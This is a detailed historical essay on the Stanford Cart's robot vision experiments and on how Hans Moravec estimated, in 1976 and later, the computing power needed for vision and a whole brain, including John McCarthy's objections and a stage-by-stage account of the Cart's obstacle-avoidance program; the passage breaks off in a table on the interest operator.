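# How early robot vision experiments led Hans Moravec to estimate the computing power that seeing requires

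## The Stanford Cart and the computers that drove it

Robot vision uses a computer to work out from camera pictures what surrounds a machine and how the machine is moving. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked on it at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory from about 1971 to 1980 and then at Carnegie Mellon University, using computers that ran roughly one million instructions per second. His programs were so slow that he began to ask how much computing power vision requires, first in a 1976 essay. He then used his answer to estimate the computing power of a whole brain. The experience behind these estimates began with a vehicle called the Stanford Cart.

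### The vehicle

The Cart was a battery-powered platform on four small bicycle wheels. Moravec (1980), in his doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, described it as "like a card table, but taller". Earnest (2012), in *Stanford Cart*, writes that James Adams, a mechanical engineering graduate student, built it in 1960–61, before the laboratory took an interest in it. Adams wanted to test whether a person on Earth could steer a lunar rover by television. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return, and Adams simulated this delay with a loop of magnetic tape. With it, drivers lost reliable control above about 0.2 miles per hour. A second student, Paul Braisted, added an analog computer that put a bright dot on the screen where the vehicle would be when the current command took effect, which let drivers manage 5 miles per hour.

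The Cart then sat unused until 1966, when Les Earnest, the AI laboratory's executive officer and the author of that history, talked Adams into lending it for work on a robot road vehicle. The radio equipment had vanished by then. The Cart's only sensor was now a television camera, and it carried no computer. An onboard transmitter broadcast the picture to the building, where a converter turned it into numbers and a computer processed them and sent driving commands back by radio.

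### Pixels, instructions and shared machines

The converter could divide a picture into about 256 rows and 256 columns of squares, called pixels, or some 65,000 in all. It gave each pixel a number for its brightness, with up to 64 shades of grey. To process a picture, a computer has to fetch these numbers from memory and add, multiply or compare them. Each such step is an instruction, and Moravec measured the speed of computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

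The laboratory first used the Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-6, then its PDP-10 with a KA-10 processor, and later a faster PDP-10 processor, the KL-10. Bell, Kotok and colleagues, who worked on the project that built these machines, gave average speeds for them in *The Evolution of the DECsystem 10* (1978). Earnest gave higher speeds but didn't describe a method.

| Processor | First shipped | MIPS, Bell and colleagues | MIPS, Earnest |
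|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-6 | June 1964 | 0.25 | none given |
| KA-10 | September 1967 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| KL-10 | June 1975 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

The lower figures seem more reliable. Schmidt (1971), in *A Study of the Real-Time Control of a Computer-Driven Vehicle*, put the PDP-10's instruction time at about 3 microseconds, or 0.33 MIPS. Some of the disagreement may come from the mix of instructions, since by Schmidt's timings an addition took 2.75 microseconds and a multiplication 9.81. The ratio between the two PDP-10 processors' speeds is more certain. Bell and colleagues' figures make the KL-10 4.7 times as fast as the KA-10, Earnest's make it 3.8 times as fast, and the manufacturer, DIGITAL (1997), put it at four. *Slow, risky 3D navigation (1 MIPS)*, a later web page about the Cart, gives a round figure of 1 MIPS for the Cart's PDP-10, which falls between the speeds of the two processors.

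A program that spent 100 instructions on every pixel of one picture would execute about 6.6 million instructions. This would take 26 seconds on the PDP-6, 17 on the KA-10 and a little under 4 on the KL-10, while a television camera produces 30 pictures a second.

Nobody at the laboratory had a computer to themselves. Under time-sharing, many people use one computer at once and the processor switches between their jobs. John McCarthy, who directed the laboratory, had defined time-sharing partly as giving each user the illusion of having a large computer of his own. Bell and colleagues adopted this definition, and their first scheduler gave each waiting job half a second in turn. This was fine for typing in programs but poor for driving a vehicle, because Schmidt could count only on "an unspecified fraction" of the processor's cycles. The elapsed time might be several times his program's running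 time.

A vision program works in real time if it keeps up with a robot that moves without stopping to compute. The time this allows depends on the robot. The Cart's top speed in Schmidt's day was about 5 miles per hour, or 7 feet per second, so he estimated that a program had at most a few seconds.

### Distance from two pictures

When a camera moves sideways, near things shift across the picture more than far things do. Stereo vision turns the shift into a distance. For two pictures taken side by side the rule is

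*shift = focal length of the lens × distance between camera positions ÷ distance to the object*

Schmidt worked an example with a house 100 metres away, cameras 1 metre apart and a lens of 12.5 millimetres. Between the two images, the house shifts by 0.125 millimetres on the image plane, about the spacing of one pixel. A measured shift of one pixel therefore means 100 metres and a shift of two means 50, and the program can't measure distances in between unless it can measure fractions of a pixel. Schmidt thought this hardly good enough for describing a road scene. The error is much smaller for closer objects. An object 10 metres away shifts by ten pixels, so a mistake of one pixel changes the measured distance to about 9 or 11 metres.

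The arithmetic is simple once the program knows which point in the second picture corresponds to a given point in the first. Finding that point takes much more computing, because the program has to compare a patch of one picture with many places in the other. In Schmidt's timings of a related job, the PDP-10 took 155 milliseconds to slide a general pattern 50 pixels wide along one line of 256 pixels, multiplying and adding at every position. Doing this for all 256 lines of a picture would have taken about 40 seconds. Schmidt left depth out of his own work because he had no practical way to measure it and "not enough time to process it if I did".

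### Schmidt's line follower, 1967–1971

Rod Schmidt, an electrical engineering student and radio amateur, worked on the Cart from 1967 to 1971, according to a chronology that Moravec wrote in 1974 and later printed as an appendix to his thesis. Schmidt spent much of that time on the Cart's radio links, then wrote a program that drove it along a white line at about 0.8 miles per hour.

The program examined only two horizontal cuts of each picture. Along each cut it slid a window as wide as the line, added up the brightness inside, and took the place with the highest total as a candidate. Because the window weighted every pixel equally, moving it one place took only one addition and one subtraction, which reduced the time per line from 155 milliseconds to 1.8. The program then sampled a few points between the candidates on the two cuts to decide whether they lay on the same line. It also used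 the steering commands to predict where the line should appear next, and searched only around that place.

Moravec later wrote that this program worked occasionally and "taxed the processing power of the PDP-6". Schmidt's figures fit that description only loosely. The PDP-10 analyzed the pictures and the PDP-6 sent commands to the vehicle. The whole guidance cycle ran once a second and took about 100 milliseconds, so the computers were not at their limit. The cycle was that short because the program discarded nearly everything in the picture. Computing power became a limit when the program could not discard so much. If a shadow hid the line, trying every combination of brightness setting and position took about 10 seconds, in which the Cart would have rolled 12 feet. Schmidt therefore had the program prepare several seconds of predicted steering in advance, and the Cart halted if those commands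 ran out before the program found the line again.

Schmidt's second program is better evidence that slow computing did harm. It divided a picture into regions and compared their outlines with those in a stored picture, so that a vehicle might recognise an intersection where it had to turn. So far it had dealt only with indoor scenes. Schmidt cut it down to fit the time a moving vehicle would allow, and wrote that the result was "a program insufficiently reliable to use". He added that a more reliable version would have been too slow to drive with.

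Schmidt, the first person to finish a thesis on driving the Cart by computer, had felt the shortage of computing power, but he thought the shortage of ideas was a bigger obstacle, at least for cars on ordinary roads. Cameras of the time could reproduce a brightness range of about 60 to 1 within a picture, while an outdoor scene can easily exceed 500 to 1. He expected better electronics to fix that, but he thought no extension of existing hardware or technique would supply the judgement that driving requires. He gave the example of a large box lying in the road on a windy day. A driver decides whether to swerve partly from how the box moves, because an empty one would blow about and one full of cement would not. Schmidt held that driving takes most of what a person knows about the world, and he advised researchers to try factories and planetary exploration instead.

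### Baumgart's world model, 1970–1973

Bruce Baumgart, the next student to take up the Cart, thought line following was no solution because it did not generalise. Baumgart (1972), in *Robot Vehicle Vision*, proposed to "model it to death" with a detailed three-dimensional model of the laboratory's surroundings, entered by hand. A program would draw the view expected from the camera's supposed position, and the differences between the drawing and the real picture would show where the camera actually was. The Cart would take a picture, process it, drive blindly for between 1 and 20 feet, and then repeat the cycle.

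By Moravec's account, the graphics went reasonably well, but the part with the real vehicle was "a dismal failure". Baumgart had replaced the radio control link with a digital one he designed himself, his first such effort, and the Cart moved opposite to the command one time in three. He also had a computing problem, more with memory than speed, because his code and data were larger than the machine's main memory. Schmidt had given the largest possible program as 76,000 words of 36 bits each. A single picture of 256 by 256 pixels fills about 7,300 of those words at nine pixels per word, as the laboratory's converter packed them in Schmidt's day. After trying several ways to share the load between programs, Baumgart settled for running the programs one after another and passing the results through files on disk.

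A bigger and faster computer might not have saved the scheme. According to Moravec's chronology, the Cart could not drive until almost all of the system existed, and Baumgart realized that he could not finish it in a reasonable number of years.

### The transmitter

Moravec came to Stanford largely because he wanted to work on an automatic car. In 1973 he teamed up with Lynn Quam, who had made stereo maps from the pictures that the Mariner probes sent back from Mars. Quam would handle the vision and Moravec the driving. Moravec rebuilt the control link so that it worked, and began steering the Cart around the grounds by television from his office. In October 1973 (Earnest's date), he misjudged the edge of a delivery ramp by a few centimetres. The Cart fell on its side and battery acid spilled into the electronics.

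Moravec had the control link working again within a month. Schmidt had needed 18 months to build the television transmitter, and Moravec spent nine more trying to repair and then replace it. The picture from his new transmitter was good enough for ordinary television sets but not for the laboratory's converter. The best commercial offer was $4,000, ten times what the laboratory had ever spent on the Cart's hardware, though Moravec pointed out that the salaries paid during the tinkering had come to considerably more. McCarthy agreed to buy a transmitter once Moravec had shown that he could do vision.

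That makes 27 months of students' time on one component, and a faster computer would not have shortened the work. Moravec's chronology of 1974, written before he had done any vision work with the Cart, contains no complaint about processor speed. He blamed hasty construction, lack of money and lack of guidance, and compared the Cart with an imaginary robot arm that needed massive repairs after every half hour of use. He later called many of the emotions in the chronology fleeting, but it still suggests that he had not yet come to believe, after the Cart's first years, that computing power was the obstacle. That belief seems to have come with the programs he wrote next.

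### The horizon tracker and motion stereo

The demonstration for McCarthy took a month. Moravec wrote a routine, the interest operator, that picked out features, meaning small patches distinctive enough to find again in another picture. A second routine, the correlator, searched the other picture for the best match to each feature, and the program then roughly calculated distance. The laboratory then ordered the transmitter.

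With the Cart running again, he used the same two routines to drive it straight down a road. The program chose features on the distant horizon and steered to hold them in place in the picture. By the stereo rule, a very distant point hardly shifts as the Cart rolls forward, so any large sideways movement in the picture must come from the Cart turning. The program did not run in real time. The Cart moved in lurches and stood still while the KA-10 computed, for at most 15 seconds of elapsed time per stop. Even with the whole processor to itself, the program could have executed fewer than 6 million instructions in that time, or under 90 for each pixel of a full picture. A lurch was as short as a quarter of a metre when the Cart had strayed, and doubled repeatedly to many metres while all went well. Leaving out the time spent rolling, lurches of 4 metres would give a speed of about 0.6 miles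 per hour, not far below that of Schmidt's line follower.

Moravec called the program reliable, apart from the radio link. The link's 100-milliwatt signal shared a band with citizens' band radio, which was becoming a craze, and he had to raise the power to 5 watts. So a 0.4 MIPS computer was slow but sufficient for this task.

To avoid obstacles, the Cart needed to know how far away they were. Moravec first tried motion stereo, in which the vehicle's own movement supplies the second camera position. The program tracked near and far features as the Cart rolled forward and passed them to a camera solver, a subroutine by Donald Gennery. Nobody had measured how far the Cart moved or turned between pictures, so the solver had to find the motion and the distances together, as the combination that best fit all the shifts in the features' positions. Moravec (1977) described the interest operator,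 correlator and solver as parts of one system in *Towards Automatic Visual Obstacle Avoidance*. Many of the system's routines worked on pictures shrunk by powers of two, since each halving of width and height leaves a quarter as many pixels to process.

The solver gave a wrong answer about 10 to 20 percent of the time. A run needed at least tens of steps, and if the errors were independent, the chance of completing twenty steps without one was about 12 percent at the lower error rate and 1 percent at the higher. Moravec traced the failures to false matches that the program's checks missed, a problem made worse by a very poor advance estimate of how the Cart had moved. A faster computer running the same program would have made the same errors.

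Moravec took his solution from lizards he kept in a terrarium. Their eyes were on opposite sides of their heads, so their fields of view overlapped little, yet they caught flies by pouncing on them. Before pouncing, a lizard fixed one eye on the fly and slowly swayed its head from side to side. Moravec similarly gave the Cart a motorised slider that moved the camera sideways in precise steps while the vehicle stood still. Earnest dates the slider to 1977 and says the roboticist Victor Scheinman helped build it. The slider fixed the distance between camera positions in advance, and taking nine pictures at each stop let Moravec check one match against many others. Each extra picture also required more computation, which by then ran on the KL-10.

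## The 1976 estimate from the optic nerve and a PDP-10

The year before he fitted the slider, Moravec (1976) compared the PDP-10 with the human nervous system and concluded that the computer was about a million times too weak. The estimate appears in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, a manuscript dated 12 May.

The essay was mainly an argument about how to do artificial intelligence research. Moravec thought that researchers were spending their time searching for methods that needed little computing, "even where there is no evidence that they exist". He compared their position to early aviation. Langley's steam-powered aircraft had too little power for its weight, but with a strong enough engine even a shingle will fly, and engineers refine wings most effectively once they have some bad aeroplanes to experiment with. Faster computers would likewise let researchers run and compare rival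 schemes that had been too slow to try. He also noted that large brains and good eyes evolved independently in octopuses and vertebrates, and took this as a sign that intelligence is easier to construct than people assumed.

To say how much computing power was missing, Moravec needed a common unit for brains and computers. He tried two, one from vision and one from information theory.

### From the optic nerve to 1.6 million computers

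Physiologists had studied the retina and the early stages of vision in a few animals. Moravec concluded from their work that the neurons there efficiently carry out simple local operations, such as detecting edges or motion. A local operation computes a new value for each point of a picture from that point and its neighbours. His example was a high-pass filter, which subtracts from each pixel the average brightness of its neighbours, removing gradual shading and leaving edges and fine detail. His unit was one such operation applied to every pixel of a million-pixel picture.

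For human vision he used three numbers. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each connected to several of the retina's ten million light-sensitive cells, so he treated the signal from the eye as a picture of a million pixels. The eye can handle about ten pictures a second. And the visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, so he assumed that each picture goes through a thousand operations in succession. This gives

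*10 pictures a second × 1,000 operations per picture = 10,000 operations a second*

Each of these covers a million pixels, so the visual system would work out ten billion pixel values a second.

For the computer he took a filter in tightly hand-coded machine language. The KA-10 needed at least 10 seconds to apply it to a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, not counting delays from time-sharing. Such a picture has about a sixteenth of a million pixels, so a million-pixel picture would take 160 seconds, if it fitted in memory. (It would barely have fitted. At nine pixels to a word, the picture and its filtered copy would fill almost 90 percent of the 262,144 words that Moravec gave as the machine's memory.) The KA-10 therefore managed 1/160 of an operation a second, and the visual system was faster by a factor of

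*10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million*

Moravec then divided the figure by ten, because a program on a general-purpose computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. This left 160,000, which he rounded to "a mere 100,000 PDP-10 equivalents". That is 100,000 MIPS if each machine runs a million instructions a second, as he assumed elsewhere in the essay, or 38,000 MIPS at the 0.38 MIPS that Bell and colleagues gave for the KA-10.

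Other values for his assumptions would change the ratio of 1.6 million as follows.

| Assumption | Moravec's value | Alternative | Resulting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels per picture | 1 million nerve fibres | 10 million light-sensitive cells | 16 million |
| Pictures a second | 10 | 30, as in television | 4.8 million |
| Operations in succession | 1,000 | 100 | 160,000 |
| Time to filter 256 by 256 pixels | 10 seconds | 2 seconds | 320,000 |
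| Programming language | machine code | interpreted Lisp | 16 to 160 million |
| Share of the operations needed | all | one tenth | 160,000 |

The thousand operations are the least certain of these estimates. Moravec inferred them from the thickness of tissue, assuming that the cortex does as much computing for its size as the retina does. He also assumed that the picture still has a million points at the thousandth operation, although he described the later layers as increasingly abstract. If the picture instead halved in width and height after every hundred operations, the whole sequence would take only as much computation as about 133 operations at full size, and the ratio would fall to roughly 210,000. When he redid the calculation in the 1980s, he started from the retina alone, where physiologists knew much better what the neurons compute.

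The 10 seconds for the filter also looks high for the example he chose. That is about 150 microseconds per pixel, or nearly 60 instructions on a KA-10. Schmidt's running-total shortcut took 1.8 milliseconds per line, so applying it to every row and then every column would take a little under a second. Unpacking the pixels and subtracting the averages would add to that, but 2 seconds seems possible. However, the shortcut doesn't work for operations that weight neighbouring pixels unequally, and by Schmidt's timings a wide pattern with unequal weights would have needed 40 seconds for a full picture. So 10 seconds is a fair figure for a typical operation.

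The estimate counts programmed computers, so it depends on the programming language. Moravec wrote that interpreted Lisp, which is easier to program in, would need 10 to 100 times as many machines as machine code. Far fewer PDP-10s would be enough if someone took them apart and rebuilt the components to do only this job, and in a version of the essay from the following year he added "perhaps only one!"

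### From 40 billion neurons to a million computers

The other calculation left vision out altogether. Moravec wanted a measure of computing that didn't depend on how a machine works inside. He reasoned that things which compute a great deal change in complicated and unexpected ways, while a stationary rock is predictable and computes next to nothing. Information theory has a measure of unpredictability. If a system can go to any of *N* next states with equal probability, the change is worth log₂ *N* bits, and dividing by the time it takes gives what Moravec called compute power:

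*compute power = log₂ N ÷ t*

When some states are likelier than others, a longer formula, which adds up −*p* log₂ *p* over all the states, gives a lower figure.

Moravec assumed that the KA-10 executed one instruction every microsecond. Each instruction could be any of 32 kinds, use any of 16 accumulators (the processor's working registers) and refer to any of 262,144 memory locations. That makes 2²⁷ possible instructions, or 27 bits each, so a million instructions a second come to 27 million bits a second.

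This figure is too high because many different sequences of instructions have the same outcome. Moravec allowed for the extreme case, in which the order of the instructions never matters. The million instructions executed in one second can come in 1,000,000! orders (the product of all the whole numbers up to a million), and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 18.5 million. Subtracting it leaves 8.5 million bits a second. Data arriving from a disk would add less than a million, so he gave the machine's limit as 10 million.

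For the brain he assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and each able to change once a millisecond. If every combination of changes is possible, the brain has

*40 billion bits ÷ 0.001 seconds = 40 trillion bits a second*

This is 4 million times the KA-10's limit. Moravec called it about a million, and at this level of precision the difference hardly matters.

Moravec listed his assumptions and called them "not unassailable". He assumed that the processing took place in the neurons and their connections rather than in a more compact chemical code, that evolution had used the neurons reasonably efficiently, and that each neuron was a simple switch.

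Different values for several of the numbers could raise or lower the ratio by a factor of about ten. With the KA-10 at 0.38 MIPS, the same formulas give it only 3.8 million bits a second, and the ratio rises to about 11 million. In his section on animals, Moravec put a nervous system with near-human intelligence at a hundred billion neurons, which would multiply the ratio by 2.5. The ratio could also be lower, because a neuron that seldom fires is easy to predict. If it fires ten times a second on average, the longer formula gives 0.08 bits per millisecond instead of Moravec's 1, and the ratio falls by a factor of 12. The assumption that neurons are simple could matter more, because the brain's figure might be thousands of times higher if each of a neuron's connections does separate work.

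The estimate depends much more on how one measures the computer's power. Moravec treated the brain as hardware that evolution could wire in any way, but he treated the KA-10 as a finished machine that could only obey instructions. He pointed this out himself and also calculated the power of a processor that could be rewired for each task. If it were made of 100,000 devices that switch in 100 nanoseconds, it would have a compute power of a trillion bits a second, and the brain would be only 40 times as powerful. At the other extreme, a person sharing the machine with other users and running an interpreted program might get 10,000 bits a second, which makes the brain 4 billion times as powerful. The figure of a million applies to someone who has the whole KA-10 and writes perfect machine code for it.

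The measure also rates very simple hardware highly. A standard logic gate of the time switched in 10 nanoseconds, so Moravec rated it at 100 million bits a second. On that basis, 400,000 gates would equal a brain. He accepted such conclusions, and thought it likely that a million gates of a newer type, plus a trillion bits of slower storage, could behave like a human nervous system if connected correctly. But gates that switched at random would get the same score. Compute power is at best an upper limit on useful computing, and it does not show how to find the right connections.

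### How well the two results agree

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a popular version of the essay he later revised, Moravec (1976) wrote that he had derived the factor of a million "in two different ways". However, the optic-nerve calculation covers only vision, while the neuron count covers the whole brain.

Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, explained how the estimates fit together. The visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, so if vision needs 100,000 PDP-10s, the whole brain needs a million. But he reached 100,000 differently this time, and he made an arithmetic error. A typical computer took about two minutes per retinal operation, or 30 an hour. The cortex did 10,000 a second, which he converted to 3 million an hour and divided by 30 to get 100,000. The correct conversion is 36 million an hour, which gives a ratio of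 1.2 million for vision and 12 million machines for the whole brain.

The two estimates agree again if one divides by ten for operations that a program can skip, as Moravec did in 1976. But he never measured that factor, so the agreement only weakly supports either number. Both estimates also rest on the assumption that the nervous system uses its neurons efficiently. If it doesn't, both are too high.

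### The estimate came before the obstacle runs

The Cart's best-known runs, in which it used the slider to steer around obstacles, took place in 1979, so they cannot have led to Moravec's 1976 estimate. His *Publications* lists the film of the obstacle work under November 1979 and his thesis under May 1980. It also lists the essay under May 1975, but this looks like a mistake, because the manuscript cites magazine articles from early 1976.

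Moravec had some experience of slow vision programs by then. The list includes a progress report on the Cart that he wrote with Gennery in July 1976, so work on motion stereo was probably under way when he wrote the essay. But he used very little of this experience in his calculations. Most of the numbers come from anatomy and the PDP-10's specifications, and the only timing of a vision routine is the filter's 10 seconds.

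In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled an earlier start. He wrote that simple stereo vision in the early 1970s quickly made it obvious that the PDP-10 was far too slow to work in real time. He then compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits, arrived at about a trillion operations a second, and first wrote this up in 1974.

The trillion is consistent with the essay, since a million PDP-10s running a million instructions a second each would together run a trillion. The essay's figure of 40 trillion is in bits, a different unit. The date of 1974 is harder to confirm. Moravec's list has a report from June of that year called *Locomotion, Vision and Intelligence*, which may be the one he had in mind, but his chronology of the Cart, written a month earlier, contains no complaint about processor speed. He also remembered putting a chart of transistor prices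 into the 1974 write-up and being able to buy a calculator for $5 by that year. In the essay's chart, the $5 calculator appears beside 1976, so he may have confused two documents.

His own experiments had a larger place in the argument by September 1977. In *Intelligent Machines*, an expanded version of the essay, Moravec (1977) described his difficulties with the motion stereo program. Although he had written it to compute only what it needed, it still took several minutes per picture. He often had to run it for hours, on tens of pictures, to tell whether a change had helped. Many ideas for improving it would have made it 10 or 100 times slower, so a typical run would have taken days or weeks. One was to take pictures much less than two feet apart, which he thought was almost certain to help and needed very little new programming.

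The experiments probably convinced Moravec that he had too little computing power, but he estimated the size of the shortage from neurons and nerve fibres.

### McCarthy's comments

McCarthy, who supervised Moravec's thesis, responded within three weeks with *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy 1976), dated 29 May. He began by doubting the essay's conclusions in general. He saw no guarantee that current ideas in artificial intelligence would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the present processing power, which is a thousand times what Moravec was asking for. He also thought that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision". He seems to have been less sure about vision, the subject Moravec knew best.

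He conceded that the shortest path to artificial intelligence "may well include the million-fold increase in ..." that Moravec proposed. So the two men could have agreed to buy faster computers even if they disagreed about whether they were strictly necessary.

Most of McCarthy's other comments were about the natural history. Moravec had written that neural nets must have overwhelming advantages, since nearly all animals have them. McCarthy called this argument fallacious, because a designer can build things that evolution could never reach, though he allowed that Moravec might only have been comparing nerves with hormones. He wanted evidence that squid and octopuses use their light displays to communicate, and he asked whether Moravec's question about the abilities of giant squid was rhetorical. He found the idea of intelligent conflict between squid and sperm whales "far out". Moravec had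 doubted that modern humans are individually the most intelligent animals on the planet, but McCarthy thought they probably are.

McCarthy also remarked that evolution seems to have spent most of its two billion years on very simple organisms, perhaps on cells that had not yet developed sex. This has some bearing on Moravec's optimism, which drew on how long evolution took. If the early stages took most of that time, the later steps to intelligence may have been comparatively quick. McCarthy did not draw this conclusion, but he said he shared the general optimism.

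McCarthy called Moravec's statement that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems" "simply false". A brute-force solution is a method that would work given enough computing power. Moravec had given no examples, though his case for more power depended a good deal on the claim, because a faster computer could turn such methods into working programs only if they existed.

Moravec recalled that McCarthy wrote in many essays that existing computers were sufficient but theoretical breakthroughs were missing, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". McCarthy still held this view in *Basic Questions*, a later set of answers for general readers, where he wrote that in his opinion the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough, "if only we knew how" to program them.

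### One picture in 44 hours

In his last comment, McCarthy asked for a reduction of more than a factor of 16 to account for the operations that a program can skip. (Moravec had allowed ten, but his rounding took the ratio from 1.6 million to 100,000, which is a factor of 16.) McCarthy then used Moravec's own estimates to argue that the KA-10 could completely process a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels in 160,000 seconds, at 160 seconds for each of a thousand operations. The KL-10 would need only 32,000 seconds. McCarthy wrote that Moravec had already used several times 160,000 seconds of computer time, and that the brute-force solution to vision "should be demonstrable".

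The objection works because a demonstration does not have to run in real time. A researcher could store one picture, let the computer work on it for as long as necessary, and show that the program had understood the scene. The running times, measured in hours, are quite practical.

| Job | KA-10 | KL-10, at five times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Million pixels, all 1,000 operations | 44 hours | 8.9 hours |
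| Million pixels, a tenth of the operations | 4.4 hours | 53 minutes |
| 256 by 256 pixels, all 1,000 operations | 2.8 hours | 33 minutes |
| Million pixels, all operations, with a tenth of the machine | 18.5 days | 3.7 days |

The last row uses Moravec's estimate that time-sharing left each user with about a tenth of the processor. McCarthy's factor of five for the KL-10 is slightly generous, but with the manufacturer's factor of four, the first job would still take only one night, at 11 hours. The Cart transmitted pictures of only 256 by 256 pixels, so a brute-force program could have processed one in about half an hour.

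Nobody gave such a demonstration, because nobody knew which thousand operations to run. This counts heavily against the claim that, at least for vision, the solution was already known and needed only a fast enough machine. Speed may still have mattered for other reasons.

His argument about trying rival schemes is stronger, because finding a method takes many more runs than demonstrating one. Suppose a researcher has two versions of the full program and, as Moravec reported of his own work, needs tens of pictures to tell which is better. Testing one version on 20 pictures of a million pixels each takes 178 hours on a KL-10, or more than a week with no other users. That allows about 49 tests a year, or about five with a tenth of the machine's time. A computer a million times as fast as the KA-10 would finish the same test in just over three seconds. By this reckoning, computers in 1976 could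 have been fast enough to process a single picture but too slow for the research.

The calculation assumes that every test repeats all thousand operations, but a careful researcher could often avoid that by saving the results of the operations already chosen and testing only the next one. Each test would take the KA-10 about 10 seconds on a small picture, so trying a hundred candidates on 20 pictures would take under six hours. Moravec argued in the essay that designing a complicated thing in stages requires far less searching than designing it all at once. His reasoning therefore implies that the computers he had could have handled the first stages of a brute-force vision program.

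Working this way is difficult because someone has to judge each stage before the later ones exist. A filter that sharpens edges may produce a good-looking image and still discard something that the five-hundredth operation needs. If the only reliable test is whether the finished program understands the scene, then each change means running everything again, and Moravec's complaint about speed is justified. If people can recognise good intermediate results, McCarthy has the stronger position. Neither of them discussed whether people can do this, although the value of the trial-and-error argument depends on it.

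Moravec's own work gives some support to McCarthy's demand for more than a factor of 16. The horizon tracker needed at most 15 seconds per stop on the KA-10. By the essay's figures, that is enough time to apply a simple filter to a small picture one and a half times, yet it was enough for steering. A program with a narrow job can evidently skip nearly all the processing, but the horizon tracker couldn't tell a tree from a person or notice an obstacle in the road. Nobody knew how much a program could skip and still see as people do, so Moravec's factor of ten and McCarthy's larger factor were both guesses.

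Moravec changed little in response. He kept the sentence about known brute-force solutions in *Intelligent Machines* the next year, although he replaced "probably" with "perhaps" in his claim that humans were not individually the most intelligent animals. In 1978 he also made a narrower claim that is easier to defend, writing that while it was controversial how long the right programs would take to write, computers were too small and too slow for many critical experiments. He continued to disagree with McCarthy, writing in a later exchange on a site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that McCarthy, his followers and others had made "a giant mistake" in how they expected to achieve full intelligence.

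McCarthy knew that slow computers had made his student's work harder. In a June 1980 reference for Moravec, McCarthy (1980) wrote that for almost 20 years computer scientists had wanted a vehicle that could steer itself around obstacles, and that Moravec's program was the first to do it among ordinary objects. He added that the work had involved carefully optimising the programs "to make them run as fast as possible".

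## How the Cart turned nine pictures into a path

By 1979 Moravec had combined the interest operator, the correlator and the slider in a program that steered the Cart around obstacles. A person drove the Cart to the start of a course by remote control and gave the program a destination, such as 50 metres forward and 20 to the right. According to Moravec's thesis, the program repeated one cycle until the Cart arrived or the run failed. It took nine pictures, measured the distance to about 30 features, planned a route that kept clear of them, and drove the Cart about a metre. Then it took nine more pictures and used the features it had already measured to work out where the Cart had actually gone.

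| Stage | What enters | What leaves | Processor time on the KL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, once before a run | a picture of a wall of painted spots | formulas that correct the camera's distortion | none given |
| Interest operator | the middle picture of the nine | about 30 features | 75 milliseconds |
| Correlator | one feature and another picture | the position of the best match | 50 milliseconds |
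| Slider stereo | a feature's positions in nine pictures | the distance to the feature | 0.4 seconds per feature, for eight searches |
| Motion solver | features' positions in space before and after a move | how far the Cart moved and turned | 1 to 2 seconds |
| Path planner | the obstacles and the destination | a route, and motor commands for its first 0.75 metres | none given |

These times make up only a small part of the 10 to 15 minutes that a whole cycle took.

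### Correcting the camera

The Cart's camera used a vidicon, a type of television tube that distorted the picture. Stereo vision measures distance from shifts of a few pixels between pictures, so any shifts added by the lens and tube would cause errors. Moravec therefore parked the Cart a precise distance from a wall with a 3-metre square of painted spots. The spots were 5 centimetres wide and 30 centimetres apart, with a cross in the middle of the square.

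The calibration program first had to find the spots. It shrank the picture to 64 by 64 pixels and computed its Fourier transform, which expresses a picture as a sum of waves of brightness. A regular grid produces strong waves at its own spacing and angle, so the program could use the transform to calculate how far apart the spots were and how much the grid was tilted. It located one spot near the centre and measured its midpoint, then moved one grid spacing to look for the next. It worked outwards in this way until it had found them all. The cross marked the middle of the grid.

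The program now had two positions for each spot, the one in the picture and the one that an ideal camera would have shown. It fitted two polynomials, for horizontal and vertical position, to convert the first into the second. These were usually of third degree:

*x′ = c₀ + c₁x + c₂y + c₃x² + c₄xy + c₅y² + c₆x³ + c₇x²y + c₈xy² + c₉y³*

The program chose the coefficients by least squares, minimising the sum of the squared errors over all the spots. Together the two polynomials had 20 coefficients, and they corrected for the camera's tilt, roll and focal length and for slow changes in the tube. After much adjustment on 20 widely varying pictures, the program handled the next 50 without an error.

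During a run, the program applied the polynomials only to the positions of features. Thirty features in nine pictures make 270 positions, whereas correcting the pictures would have meant computing new positions for more than half a million pixels. Because the pictures stayed uncorrected, the correlator had to compare patches that the camera had distorted in slightly different ways.

### Picking out about 30 features

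The pictures were 240 pixels high and 256 wide. The program stored each one with a series of smaller copies. In *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover*, Moravec (1983) explained that the program made each copy by averaging groups of four pixels in the previous image into one. The first copy was 120 by 128 pixels and the fourth was 15 by 16, so the four copies added only a third to the number of pixels.

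The interest operator worked on the half-size copy of the middle picture. A patch of blank wall makes a poor feature because it looks the same as the wall next to it, and a patch on a straight edge looks the same as any other patch along that edge. A corner differs from its surroundings in every direction. Moravec measured this difference by taking a small square window and adding up the squared differences in brightness between adjacent pixels, for one direction at a time:

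*sum for a direction = Σ (brightness of a pixel − brightness of its neighbour in that direction)²*

The operator calculated four sums (horizontal, vertical and the two diagonals) and used the smallest as the window's score. Brightness doesn't change along an edge, so the sum in that direction is zero or close to it, and the window gets a low score however sharp the edge is.

The table shows this calculation for four windows of 3 by 3 pixels, all with the same two brightness levels. It includes only pairs with both pixels inside the window, as does the version of the operator in lecture notes from the University of Central Florida (UCF).

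| Window, row by row | Content | Horizontal | Vertical | Diagonal down-right | Diagonal down-left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 10 50 / 10 10 50 / 10 10 50 | vertical edge | 4,800 | 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 0 |
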